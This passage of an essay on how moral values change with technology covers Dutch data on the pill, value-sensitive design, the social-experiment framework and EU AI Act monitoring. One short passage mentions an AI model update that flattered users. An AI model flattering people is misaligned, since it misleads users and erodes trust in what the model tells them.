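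According to Swierstra, Immanuel Kant also argued that morality cannot change because, if it could, others could rightly condemn us today for doing what was our duty yesterday, which would be unjust. The injustice arises only if people must judge yesterday's act by today's standard. They could instead judge each act by the standard in force at the time, as courts normally do when a law changes. Kant's argument is therefore a good reason not to condemn people retroactively, but it doesn't show that morality cannot change.

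A realist can also accept that duties change while values stay the same. Swierstra points out that a person who can't swim and has no other way to help has no duty to save someone who is drowning. If they learn to swim, or a boat becomes available, they may acquire that duty, although the drowning person's life is worth no more than before. Similarly, a car without seat belts may become unacceptable once seat belts exist, even if safety has always mattered just as much.

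### Values as desires

If values are desires, they can change as desires do. This view also explains how people know their values and why values motivate them. Its main difficulty is relativism. If cruelty were valuable to whoever desired it, nobody could criticise a cruel person except by reporting a different desire.

Defenders therefore appeal to improved desires, which may be the desires people would have if they were fully informed, or their desires about their own desires. For example, a smoker who craves a cigarette may wish she didn't, and the wish seems a better guide to her values than the craving. But people can also have unethical wishes about their desires. And philosophers already have to make value judgements to decide which conditions would improve a person's desires.

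Van de Poel discusses another refinement, from the philosopher Graham Oddie. People who care about each other want each other's desires to be fulfilled, so they have a reason to adjust their own. Under fairly undemanding conditions, everyone in a group ends up desiring the same thing, and that shared desire is a better candidate for a value.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Ann wants the bar next door to stop playing music at ten in the evening, and Carl wants it to stop at two in the morning. If each gives the other's wish as much weight as their own, both settle on midnight. But if Carl cares only about himself, he stays at two while Ann keeps moving halfway towards him, to midnight, then one o'clock, then half past one, until she wants almost exactly what he wants. They now agree, but only because she kept taking his wishes into account while he ignored hers. Oddie concludes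 that some part of value cannot be reduced to desire, and van de Poel agrees.

### Values as justified beliefs

Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, and value change as a change in *justified* beliefs about what is valuable. New information or experience can justify such a change. This account suits technology well because people lack experience of a new device at first and learn from living with it.

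A change of opinion counts as learning only if it is justified. Suppose two towns stop minding the noise from their wind turbines, one after a careful study finds that residents sleep as well as before, and the other after the turbines' owner starts sponsoring the football club. A survey would record the same change in attitude in both towns, but only the first has gained a good reason to think that the noise does not matter.

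The weakness of this account is that a belief has to be about something. If privacy's value were only people's belief that privacy is valuable, it would be unclear what they believed. Van de Poel avoids this problem by allowing that justified beliefs may change while what is valuable "in a more objective, moral sense" does not. But his account then describes what people have reason to believe about values and leaves open what values are. That may be enough for designers, who can only act on the best reasons they have.

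### Values as tools

Van de Poel and Kudina give a pragmatist account of values as tools that people revise in unsettling situations. Realists justify a choice by appealing to a value as a fixed foundation, whereas on the pragmatist account the value connects the choice to past experience and other people's judgements, and the choice is justified by how well it fits with them.

Dewey also rejected final or intrinsic values. He thought every end is provisional and serves as a means to some further end. On that view, the realist argument that intrinsic values cannot change has nothing to apply to.

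The account's main attraction is that it lets values change while keeping them partly objective, not just a matter of taste. A technology can create an unsettling situation whatever people want or believe, and whether a proposed solution works depends largely on conditions in the world. For example, a town can't protect itself from a flood by redefining safety.

It is less clear what counts as a solution to a moral problem. In the invented benefits agency, officials could end the complaints about delayed payments by making it useless to complain. A pragmatist can reply that the claimants would still be in trouble, so the situation would not be settled. That is a good reply, but it relies on the judgement that the claimants' trouble matters as much as the officials' peace and quiet. People in a society that lacked this judgement might think their values were working well.

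### The pill in the Netherlands

The contraceptive pill is a good test because many writers credit it with changing morality. Swierstra calls it a "motor of moral change". Before it arrived, the dominant morality in the Netherlands limited sex to marriage and was stricter with women than with men. Ketting, in *De seksuele revolutie van jongeren*, a Dutch article on the sexual revolution among young people, gives the percentage of adults aged 21 to 64 who agreed with various statements:

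| Statement | 1965 | 1975 | 1980 | 1986/87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex before marriage is acceptable | 21% | 58% | 72% | 76% |
| Parents should decide when a 20-year-old daughter comes home | 53% | 13% | 6% | 11% |

Ketting thinks the majority's change of sides was especially important. Parents who had taken a rule for granted now had to defend it to a daughter whose friends were allowed to do more.

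Many adults must have changed their minds about sex before marriage, because approval rose by 37 percentage points in ten years, more than generational replacement alone can explain. Some social scientists, such as Ronald Inglehart, hold that people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a society's values change mainly as one generation replaces another. But in ten years, only about 10 of the 44 yearly age groups between 21 and 64 are replaced. If all the age groups were the same size, this could raise approval by at most 23 points, even if everyone who left the range disapproved and everyone who entered it approved. The generation born after the war was unusually large, which raises the limit somewhat, but not enough to account for the whole rise.

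The pill did not start the change by itself. A 1911 law banned the open sale of contraceptives (Zwiers, 2023, *De opmars van de pil werd gehinderd door morele bezwaren*). When the pill reached Dutch pharmacies in the early 1960s, its maker presented it as a medicine for regulating menstruation, with temporary infertility as a side effect. Doctors prescribed it mainly to married women who already had several children. Parliament repealed the law in 1969, and 40% of women aged 15 to 44 were taking the pill by 1975.

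Young people's sexual behaviour had begun to change before most of them could get the pill. About 7% of Dutch women who turned 20 in the 1940s later said they had had sex before that age. The figure rose to 19% by the early 1960s and 65% by about 1980. Part of this rise may reflect greater honesty, since Ketting suspects that girls in the 1960s understated their experience and boys exaggerated theirs. But the number of pregnancies among unmarried women also rose during the 1960s, which is harder to explain by greater honesty.

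### How the pill could change a society's morality

Van de Poel explains the change in four steps:

1. A new technology, the pill, becomes available.
2. It changes the consequences of people's options.
3. Individuals respond by acting differently.
4. Their actions add up to a new dominant morality, which none of them need have intended.

This explanation assumes that many people already wanted a more liberal morality, although the social norm was still traditional. Swierstra describes morality similarly, as a field of competing values in which technology can affect which ones prevail. He notes that some Dutch people had rejected the old rules long before the pill and that others still live by them. In his view, people mostly agree about which values matter and differ over how much each counts. This is close to Schwartz's idea that values only change rank. The Dutch case fits that idea well,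 because independence and pleasure gained importance relative to tradition.

Condoms had existed since the Middle Ages, so the possibility of sex without pregnancy cannot be the whole explanation. Van de Poel points out that a woman could take the pill for medical reasons, and at a different time from having sex, which made it less taboo. The pill was also much more reliable, which changed the minds of family doctors. They had hesitated to prescribe contraceptives because they feared that failures would lead to more abortions.

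Some invented figures show how a more reliable contraceptive could reverse the conclusion of a doctor who wants to prevent abortions. She expects that if she prescribes nothing, 20 of 100 unmarried couples will have sex anyway and half of those will face an unplanned pregnancy, which makes 10. If she prescribes an older method, she expects 80 couples to have sex and 15% of them to face a pregnancy, which makes 12, so she refuses. The pill fails only 1% of the time, so she expects fewer than one pregnancy among the 80 couples. She now has a strong reason to prescribe it, although her desire to prevent abortions hasn't changed.

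(The number of abortions did not in fact change much. Van de Poel repeats Ketting's explanation that people came to see pregnancy as something to plan, so they became less willing to accept an accidental one.)

Marie and Zwiers (2025), in *Religious Barriers to Birth Control Access*, provide stronger evidence of what the pill did. They analysed records of more than 800,000 women born between 1944 and 1954. Those born from 1950 onwards could legally get the pill before they turned 21. They compared these women with those born earlier, in places with more and less support for the conservative Protestant parties that had voted to keep the ban. Where other parties' vote share was about 10% higher, motherhood before 21 fell by a further 12% and marriage before 21 by a further 6%. Where it was hard to find a doctor or pharmacist without moral objections, repeal had no effect on when women married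 or had children.

This comparison makes it likely that the pill itself changed women's lives, since other social changes, such as the women's movement, could explain the results only if they had followed the same local pattern. It also shows that existing values partly determined who could benefit. But the study measured marriages and births, so it does not show how much the pill changed people's moral views about sex.

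### Did moral values change too?

Nickel and colleagues write that the contraceptive pill led privacy and autonomy to replace chastity and fidelity in public discourse. Van de Poel accepts that people's views changed, and most likely their desires too, but he doubts that moral values did. If moral values had changed, the sexual morality that was acceptable before the pill would have to differ from the one acceptable after it, and he sees "no obvious factor" that would justify such a difference.

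His doubt is most convincing about the parts of the old morality that had little to do with pregnancy. Before the sexual revolution, the law did not recognise rape within marriage. Contraception did not make it wrong for a husband to force his wife to have sex, and if it is wrong now, it is hard to see how it could have been acceptable in 1955.

Van de Poel is less convincing about sex between unmarried people, because one relevant factor, the risk of pregnancy, did change. In the early 1960s, according to Ketting, almost 80% of teenage marriages in the Netherlands were "forced", meaning the bride was already pregnant. Someone who thought it wrong to expose a girl to that risk had a reason to disapprove of an unmarried couple having sex in 1960 and much less reason in 1975. The underlying value, protecting people from serious harm, could be the same in both years, so this does not refute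 van de Poel. But it means acceptable conduct can change even when moral values do not.

Ketting's explanation fits a pragmatist view of values. In 1950, Dutch women became able to have children at about 13 and a half but typically did not start a family until about twelve years later. Without reliable contraception, sex during those years threatened the social order. On this view, strict morality was a tool for managing that threat, and chastity lost much of its purpose when contraception became available as a better tool.

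That explains why the old morality gave way so quickly, but it doesn't show that the morality was ever justified. A rule can solve a society's problem and still be unfair to the people it burdens. This one mostly burdened girls, because it forbade them to do what it encouraged boys to do. A realist could therefore accept all of Ketting's history and still hold that the double standard was wrong from the start.

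### Are van de Poel's two accounts compatible?

In 2022 van de Poel suggested that value change is a change in justified belief and also published the pragmatist account with Kudina. The two views seem to conflict, because van de Poel and Kudina write that value change is "not primarily driven by changes in moral beliefs or human desires". They attribute it mainly to new kinds of unsettling situations.

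Much of this conflict disappears if we distinguish what a change is from what causes it. A fever is a high temperature, but an infection may cause it. In the same way, value change could be a change in justified belief that a new situation causes. The two accounts also support each other, since living through a new situation can give people the experience that justifies a new belief.

Beliefs and tools are also less different than they sound, even though a belief can be true or false and a tool can only be useful or useless. Dewey regarded general values as hypotheses, which a person can both tentatively believe and use.

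The accounts differ on what, if anything, underlies people's values. Van de Poel's belief-based account allows a realist answer, in which people gradually discover what was valuable all along. The pragmatist account describes values as human constructs and explicitly contrasts them with eternal truths. The two are compatible if "valuable" means something like "what would settle the situations people face", but not if it refers to facts that would hold whatever people experienced. Van de Poel does not choose between these readings, so the accounts are compatible as explanations of how values change but not necessarily as theories of what values are.

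### Wrong all along, or wrong since when?

Suppose that an engineer designed a cramped cage for hens in 1955, when hardly anyone objected to such cages. People now consider it cruel. The positions give different answers to the question of whether it was already a bad design:

| What values are | Was the cage bad in 1955? |
|---|---|
| Facts that do not depend on minds | Yes, if the hens' welfare matters, whether or not anyone had noticed |
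| People's actual desires | No, it became bad when people came to want better lives for hens |
| The desires of informed people | Yes, if people who knew how the hens lived would have objected |
| Justified beliefs | That depends on what people already had good reason to believe about hens |
| Tools for dealing with moral problems | The hens' condition was real, but people began to treat it as a moral problem only when it troubled somebody |
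| Ten basic motives in a changing order | The theory gives no verdict and describes only how people ranked their values |

If the cage was bad all along, some designs that everyone accepts today are probably bad too, so it makes sense to look for harms to those who cannot complain. Swierstra expects the moral status of many animals to change if brain scans show that they react to fear, pain and boredom as humans do. A realist would say the scans reveal a status the animals already had. But if the cage became bad only when people's desires changed, no research on hens in 1955 could have uncovered the fault.

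The answer also affects what people owe for the past. An egg producer who profited from a practice may have something to make up for if the practice was wrong at the time, but not if it was acceptable then. Whether to blame the engineer is a separate matter, which depends on what the engineer could have known.

On nearly all of these views, there is still a practical case for designs that people can revise. A realist should want such designs because our knowledge of values may be incomplete, and someone who identifies values with desires should want them because desires change. Van de Poel points out that justified beliefs can change too, so a device based on the best current knowledge may become unacceptable when people gain new evidence or experience, even if what is objectively valuable has not changed. Even in Schwartz's theory, priorities can shift. The case would be much weaker only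 for someone who was sure that designers had already identified every relevant value, ranked them correctly and foreseen every effect.

Designers also have to consider descriptive change, meaning change in what people actually value, because people may refuse to use a system that conflicts with their values, whether or not those values are right. If patients come to object to a clinic keeping recordings for a year, software that can delete the recordings after a week lets the clinic respond without first deciding whether the patients' privacy always mattered that much.

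## How can a system be built, monitored and revised to respond to new values?

The clinic can respond quickly to patients' objections only if its software allows shorter retention periods, someone at the clinic hears the objections, and someone has the authority to act on them. Designers can prepare the software before release, but someone has to keep monitoring objections and deciding how to respond for as long as the software is in use.

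### Four phases, repeated

Umbrello and van de Poel's design process for AI has four phases:

1. **Context:** The team studies the setting in which people will use the system and the people it will affect.
2. **Values:** The team identifies the values at stake and works out what they mean in that setting.
3. **Requirements:** The team translates the values into design requirements.
4. **Prototyping:** The team builds the system and tests it, including its effects on people's behaviour.

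In the second phase, the team looks for values the system should promote, values it should respect, and values specific to the setting. Umbrello and van de Poel take the first group from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and the second from the European Union expert group on AI. The requirements should make the system serve promoted values as far as possible within the limits set by respected values, which no acceptable design may cross. For example, a health app might be designed to detect as many outbreaks as possible, but it may not publish people's medical details to detect more.

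Prototyping normally ends at release, but Umbrello and van de Poel extend it over the system's whole life because a system that met its requirements at first may later fail to serve its intended values or have side effects that involve other values. In either case, the team repeats the design phases to revise the system. *Value Change Sensitive Design* similarly proposes monitoring a project's values and other core elements throughout implementation and maintenance.

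### A German app from the pandemic

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the process with Corona Datenspende ("corona data donation"), an app from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal agency for disease control. In April 2020 the institute asked people with smartphones and smartwatches to donate health data through the app. It collected users' age, height, weight, gender and postcode, and measurements such as heart rate and sleep. It checked the data for signs of infection, such as a raised resting heart rate, to help the institute map the spread of the coronavirus.

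Umbrello and van de Poel say this app collected donated health data, but they present it as a contact-tracing app, which would instead record who has been near whom.

The app's context was a pandemic in which public health conflicted with economic stability. The app was meant to promote health while respecting other values, including the prevention of harm, since someone might re-identify users from their data or discriminate against a district with many suspected infections. Voluntariness was a value specific to this setting, because employers or transport companies might make people use the app.

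Umbrello and van de Poel translate the prevention of harm into two norms, one about privacy and consent and the other about fairness, and derive technical requirements from them. For prototyping, they would have preferred a series of trials of increasing size, as with a new drug. The institute released the app directly because of the emergency, and Umbrello and van de Poel warn that this decision may have been unwise.

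The confusion about the app's purpose affects the analysis. Umbrello and van de Poel worry that people might switch off their phones to conceal their contacts. That would defeat a contact-tracing app, but switching off a smartwatch conceals only the wearer's heart rate. They also cite a letter from sixty Dutch scientists and experts who warned about a tracing app, partly because it might make people feel safe enough to neglect social distancing. The risk of re-identification and the pressure from employers do apply to donated health data. A team that misdescribes its system in the first phase may therefore protect people against the wrong harms.

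Umbrello and van de Poel applied their process after the institute had designed the app, so the case shows how the process works but not whether it leads to better systems.

### When should a new round begin?

A team can't act on a failure or side effect that nobody has noticed, so it needs to agree in advance on observable events that will start a review. For the benefits agency in the earlier example, these could include:

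- The number of honest claimants who fall behind with their rent because of a check rises above an agreed limit.
- Several people complain about something that no requirement covers.
- The agency starts using the tool for another benefit or another group of claimants.
- The supplier retrains or replaces the software.
- New research, a court ruling or a shift in public opinion changes what people expect of the agency.

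Van der Weij and colleagues suggest tracking values through ValueMonitor and large surveys such as the World Values Survey. Complaints are probably the best way to find a value that nobody has listed, but an agency can easily miss it. If the complaint form offers only "wrong decision", "late payment" and "rude staff", a claimant who feels humiliated by repeated checks has to choose a category that hides her point. The agency needs a category for other complaints and someone to read them.

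Different people will notice different problems. Engineers can see error rates, while the staff who answer the telephone hear about evictions. Bystanders need a way to complain that doesn't require an account or a customer number. The agency should also decide beforehand who will act on this information. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that an untested technology should be introduced only if it is clear who is responsible for monitoring, evaluating, adapting and stopping it.

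The people who know most about a system often have reasons to leave it alone. Changing it may require a supplier to pay for a redesign or an official to admit a mistake. Negotiating with everyone involved may not solve this, because van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised people and future generations. One remedy is to make it easier to start a review than to decide its outcome. For instance, a claimants' organisation could have the right to demand a review, while an official answerable to parliament decides whether to change the payment rule and publishes the reasons.

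### Three ways to prepare a design

Van der Weij and colleagues recommend three design strategies, mainly for value change that comes from outside the technology.

An adaptable design lets people change its composition or configuration, as an app does with settings for different preferences. Adaptability costs money because engineers must build, test and maintain each option. It also permits changes for the worse. A clinic that can reduce the time it keeps recordings from a year to a week may also be able to extend it to ten years.

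Flexibility in use means that people can use a product in different ways without altering it. A thermostat that residents can set by hand lets them respond if they come to care more about saving energy, whereas a fully automatic one may not. But the designers give up some control over the result, because residents can also turn the heating up. Residents who never adjust the thermostat don't benefit from its flexibility.

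A value-robust design remains good enough if people later rank, understand or specify the relevant values differently. To find one, designers describe several sets of values, score each option under every set, and choose the option with the highest average score. But this option may serve today's values less well than a design made only for them.

Technical robustness, the ability to keep working when parts, uses or conditions vary, differs from value robustness. For example, a building is technically robust if its energy use stays stable as the climate changes. But engineers may achieve this by removing settings that could go wrong, which can make the building harder to adapt when people's values change.

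### Choosing a heating system

A hypothetical choice between two heating systems for a block of flats shows what value robustness involves. Design A uses motion sensors in every room to heat only the occupied ones. Design B has one thermostat in each flat, which the residents control. The owner's advisers score each design out of ten under today's values, which put saving energy first, and under two sets of values that people might hold later.

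| Set of values | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Today's: saving energy comes first | 9 | 7 |
| Future 1: privacy at home comes first | 3 | 7 |
| Future 2: residents' control comes first | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 5.3 | 6.7 |

A is better today, and B is better on average. But a simple average treats the three sets as equally likely, and the owner may have reason to think that today's values will last. Let *p* be the probability that they do, and suppose that the two future sets are equally likely otherwise. Under the future sets, A scores 3.5 on average and B scores 6.5, so the expected scores are:

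- Design A: 9*p* + 3.5(1 − *p*)
- Design B: 7*p* + 6.5(1 − *p*)

A is the better choice only if *p*, the chance that today's values persist, exceeds 0.6. It scores 2 points more than the alternative if they persist, but an average of 3 points less if they change.

The owner could also allow for rebuilding. Suppose A could be converted into B whenever values changed, at a cost equivalent to one point. A's average score under the future sets would then rise from 3.5 to 5.5, and A would be the better choice whenever *p* exceeded one third. Choosing a design that suits today's values can therefore be reasonable if the design can be adapted later.

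A design with a good average can still fail badly under one set of values. A third design that scored 10, 10 and 1 would average 7, higher than B's average, but would be almost unacceptable under the last set. An owner who wants a design that stays good enough should also set a minimum score, such as 5 under every set, which only B would meet.

The calculation relies on the advisers' scores. The advisers have to assume that a point under one set of values is worth as much as a point under another, which people who hold those values might dispute. They also have to anticipate the future sets of values. If residents later object to something that appears in none of the three sets, such as the noise of the pump, B may not do better, despite its higher average.

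### New technology as a social experiment

Since designers can't prepare for every value, van de Poel proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to assess its social benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is partly experimental, because engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years but have very little experience of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

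His proposal draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who favoured limited social reforms that people can learn from, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that governments mostly have to "muddle through" by trial and error. For technology, this means introducing it gradually, observing its effects and correcting it. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, adds that people can learn about morality this way, including how they interpret a value in practice and how the balance between values might change.

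To work out when such an experiment is acceptable, van de Poel compared three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule. He grouped their demands under four principles of medical ethics and adapted them to technology, which gave him sixteen conditions:

| Principle | What the conditions require |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first. Monitor the effects while protecting privacy. Be able and willing to adapt or stop. Contain the risks. Expand deliberately. Stay flexible and avoid lock-in. Do not undermine society's resilience. |
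| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits. Divide responsibilities clearly. |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people affected. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. Let those affected influence the experiment and withdraw from it. |
| Justice | Protect vulnerable people, or make sure they particularly benefit. Share hazards and benefits fairly. Make harm reversible or, if that is impossible, compensate for it. |

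Van de Poel intends these conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist. People may revise the conditions as they gain experience with them.

The conditions on autonomy replace the individual informed consent that medical researchers normally need. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed informed consent for engineering in a 1983 textbook, but van de Poel finds it unworkable for most new technologies. Nobody can identify everyone a technology might affect, or fully inform people about risks that are still unknown. If everyone affected had to agree, any one person could block a technology, however much it would benefit the others.

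Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that if the group must be unanimous, a single member can still veto the experiment, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that its decision counts as informed consent. He therefore relies on collective approval. To keep a majority from sacrificing a minority, he combines it with the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and with the conditions on justice.

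### Does this turn the public into test subjects?

The word "experiment" can suggest that companies are using people as guinea pigs. In 2007, a European expert group was already worried that citizens were "routinely being enrolled without negotiation as experimental subjects". Van de Poel answers that a new technology is an experiment in practice, whatever anyone calls it, because it is likely to have unanticipated effects. People face the same risks whether or not they recognise this, but recognising it lets them demand the protections that research subjects have. Without that recognition, perhaps nobody records the results.

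This is a good answer to the claim that van de Poel's view creates the problem. But a company could call a careless release an experiment to make it sound responsible, so the view helps the public only if somebody enforces the conditions. Many consumer products can go on sale without approval from any elected body.

Withdrawing is especially hard for bystanders, who may have to leave a restaurant to avoid someone's camera glasses. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where an employee may be able to avoid a monitoring system only by resigning. When people cannot realistically withdraw, there is a strong case for applying the other conditions more strictly, for instance by starting with a smaller trial and giving those affected a real say in whether it continues.

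Stopping an experiment also may not undo its harm. A company can disable all the camera glasses it has sold, but it can't retrieve copies of recordings that people have already shared. Van de Poel's reversibility condition covers the harm as well as the device, so the company should consider those copies before the trial begins.

### Can anyone still stop a widespread system?

Another objection is that a real experiment has someone in charge who can end it. Kroes's *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* treats close monitoring and the possibility of stopping as the main reasons for thinking of new technology as an experiment. But Kroes argues that control loses its usual meaning in a sociotechnical system, according to the *Editors' Overview* of a collection on experiments and new technologies. For example, a company that sells camera glasses can't control what wearers, restaurants and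 rival companies do the way a chemist controls the temperature of a flask.

Van de Poel accepts that such experiments have no single scientific experimenter, and he expects people to learn from them by trial and error. People can learn more from some releases than from others. For example, a city that introduces a system in one district a year before the rest can compare the districts, and has some chance of separating the system's effects from those of rising rents or a new law.

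Gradual release also limits the damage, which partly answers Collingridge's worry that harms become visible only once a technology is hard to change. Suppose a device seriously harms one user in 5,000. A trial with 1,000 users has an 18% chance of including at least one such case, and a trial with 10,000 has an 86% chance. The larger trial would harm about two people on average, whereas an immediate release to ten million would harm about 2,000. The company would still have to notice the cases in the trial and connect them with the device.

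Small trials reveal little about effects that depend on how many people use a system. Learning about these effects requires some wider use, so it matters whether people can still reverse the change. For instance, the clinic could keep its old way of taking notes in working order for a year and insist on a contract that lets it change the storage period or leave with its data. Both precautions cost money, and they help little once everyone depends on the system. People may then have to change the rules around the system first and replace the equipment when it wears out.

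### What European law requires after release

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. The companies must follow a written plan to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the systems perform, and use the data to check whether the systems still comply with the Act's requirements.

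In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date did not move. As of December 2026, the dates that matter most for monitoring are:

| Date | What happens |
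|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act begins to apply in general |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as some in the administration of justice |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
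| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

Article 72 seems to have had little practical effect so far. It formally applies already, because it is outside the postponed sections, but it obliges providers to check compliance with requirements that do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed too.

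Even after those dates, the Act will apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new units of the same model without complying, as long as the design stays the same. Because of the exception for public authorities, a tool like the benefits agency's would have to comply by August 2030 even if its design did not change.

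This arrangement spares companies from rebuilding products that were legal when introduced. But it handles changes in values poorly, because a system can become objectionable without any change to its design. It may also discourage improvement, because a company that significantly redesigns an old system to respect a new value has to meet all the requirements, while a competitor that changes nothing does not.

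### What IEEE 7000 covers

IEEE 7000 is a voluntary standard for dealing with ethical values in system design. The engineering association IEEE (2021) says it covers concept exploration and development, which both come before release. The international edition (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022) sets out five processes: exploring the context, eliciting and ranking values, defining ethical requirements, designing according to risk, and managing transparency. None is specifically for running a system after release, but the standard also applies to revised products, so a team can use it for a redesign once somebody has decided one is needed.

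The main strength of value-based engineering is its search for values. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain that the team and a broad group of stakeholders ask which values the system would help or harm if many people used it, how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which principles the team wants to preserve in society. For a Viennese telemedicine company, students using this method found 54 distinct ways the platform could harm values and 63 values it could promote.

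Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Winkler warn against starting from a ready-made list of values. In one exercise, students assessed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. Those who had read a list of values that included privacy named privacy as the most important issue. A control group visited the shop without reading the list, talked to customers, and concluded that helpfulness mattered most, because staff could find customers who needed them. The customers cared less about privacy if they got this help.

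The exercise suggests that a list can narrow what people look for. But the second group, which had no list, also met the customers, and the visit alone might explain the result. Talking only to customers could also miss the concerns of the shop assistants whom the system summons.

### Would these rules detect a value nobody had listed?

Article 72 of the AI Act could lead a provider to discover a new value, but it doesn't directly require the provider to look for one. The Act defines post-market monitoring broadly, as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find out whether the system needs correcting. A provider who took this definition seriously would read unexpected complaints. But the specific duty in Article 72 is to check continued compliance with the Act's existing requirements, and a provider could fulfil it by measuring only what those requirements cover.

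The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which people can interpret broadly enough to cover many new concerns once someone has recognised them. But in the benefits example, the supplier could report equal error rates every month and never learn that claimants were losing their homes, unless it asked the agency what happened to them.

IEEE 7000 is better suited to finding unlisted values, because its questions are open and stakeholders can raise anything. But a team that follows it only before release will hear only what people can imagine at that point. To find values that emerge later, a provider could repeat the standard's questions a year after release with people who have lived with the system, and include the answers in its monitoring plan under Article 72.

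Legislators can also respond to experience directly. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 without a specific ban on "nudification" apps, which create realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. As these apps spread, the European Union added a ban in July 2026, citing technological and social developments since the Act's adoption. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and mainly protects the people in the images, who are indirect stakeholders. It is a new rule based on old values, including dignity and private life. Monitoring under Article 72 can't have prompted the ban, because the article did not yet apply when legislators adopted the ban. Legislators took almost two years to respond, even though the harm was easy to recognise.

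### How well does monitoring work?

There is little direct evidence that monitoring helps people discover new values. Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate their process with an existing app, and van der Weij and colleagues recommend monitoring without testing it. Spiekermann and Winkler report how many values people named while planning a system, but that count does not show whether the finished system caused fewer surprises. The AI Act's monitoring rules can't provide this evidence yet because the requirements they are meant to check do not yet apply.

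OpenAI quickly caught its flattering GPT-4o update, but conditions were favourable because users could see the problem themselves and engineers could restore the previous version. The company had less warning of the protests when it removed GPT-4o. Neither case shows that monitoring would detect harm to people who don't use a system.

Far fewer people may complain about a system than are harmed by it. Suppose that a system affects 100,000 people and seriously harms one in 1,000 of them, or 100 people. If one in 50 of those complains, the provider receives two complaints, which it could easily dismiss as isolated. If the people harmed are bystanders who don't know whose system it was, it may receive none. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that all is well. The provider can get better evidence by also asking a sample of the people affected.

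Researchers could test monitoring more rigorously by introducing similar systems in several towns, randomly assigning some to regular interviews with users and bystanders, and relying on ordinary complaints in the rest. An independent team would look for harms in all the towns. The comparison would show whether interviews revealed problems that complaints missed, how much sooner they revealed other problems, and whether anyone changed the system as a result. The last measure is important because an organisation can monitor a system carefully and still do nothing about what it finds.

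## Should a system be changed whenever values change?

A system may help to change the minds of people who object to it, but when the objections stop, its owner will probably take that as a sign that the system was good all along. Swierstra points out that people need norms and values to decide whether a technology is desirable, and that new technologies can unsettle them. The judgement is then partly circular, because people are using standards that the technology has helped to form.

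A Dutch parent in 1965 who disapproved of sex before marriage could count the contraceptive pill's effect on young people as a harm. Twenty years later, most Dutch adults would have seen no harm in the same effect. The pill probably contributed to that change, so its later acceptance doesn't show by itself whether the later view was right.

People can get used to a technology whether or not it is good, so their eventual acceptance doesn't settle whether it should have been changed. Some enthusiasts for technology, as Swierstra describes them, think there is nothing to worry about because values always adapt in the end. They point to vaccinations, trains and in vitro fertilisation, which all shocked people at first. Most people can now give good reasons for accepting these three, but the same argument would apply to any technology that stayed in use long enough for people to get used to it,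 including a bad one.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable to argue against the view that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion hardly justifies keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. If everyone's preferences adapted completely to whatever happened, every policy would satisfy them, so satisfying them would not help in choosing a policy.

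Elster objects that such preferences are not autonomous. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes this from an objection by Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who judge people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. People who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to be content with very little. Their contentment is then a bad measure of how well they live, whereas a standard such as being able to stay healthy or move about freely does not become lower when they expect less.

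Suppose a company installs software that photographs its employees' screens every ten minutes. In the first year 70 of its 100 employees object, and three years later only 30 do. They may have learned that managers use the pictures only to fix faults, which would be a good reason to stop objecting. They may have had nowhere else to work and stopped wanting privacy they couldn't have. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind, and the company replaced 40 objectors who resigned with people who don't mind the software. As with the two towns and their wind turbines, a survey could not tell these cases apart. Using Nussbaum and Sen's approach, we would instead ask, for example, whether employees can still complain about a manager to a colleague without fear. If they can't, they have lost that freedom, even if they no longer miss it.

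Not all adaptation is suspect. Someone who loses her hearing and takes up painting may be glad that her interests changed. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that we can tell which ones are by considering the person's own appraisal of them. The company could ask employees whether they still stand by their view once they know how they came to hold it. But their appraisal may have adapted too, so the company could also switch the software off for two months and see whether people want it back, or ask for the views of employees at a similar firm that never had it.

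The pill doesn't fit the fable well, because it gave people an option instead of taking one away. A woman who came to value sexual independence after 1965 had not lowered her hopes to match what she could get. That makes the new values less suspect than the employees' indifference, though it doesn't prove them correct.

### Accepted and acceptable

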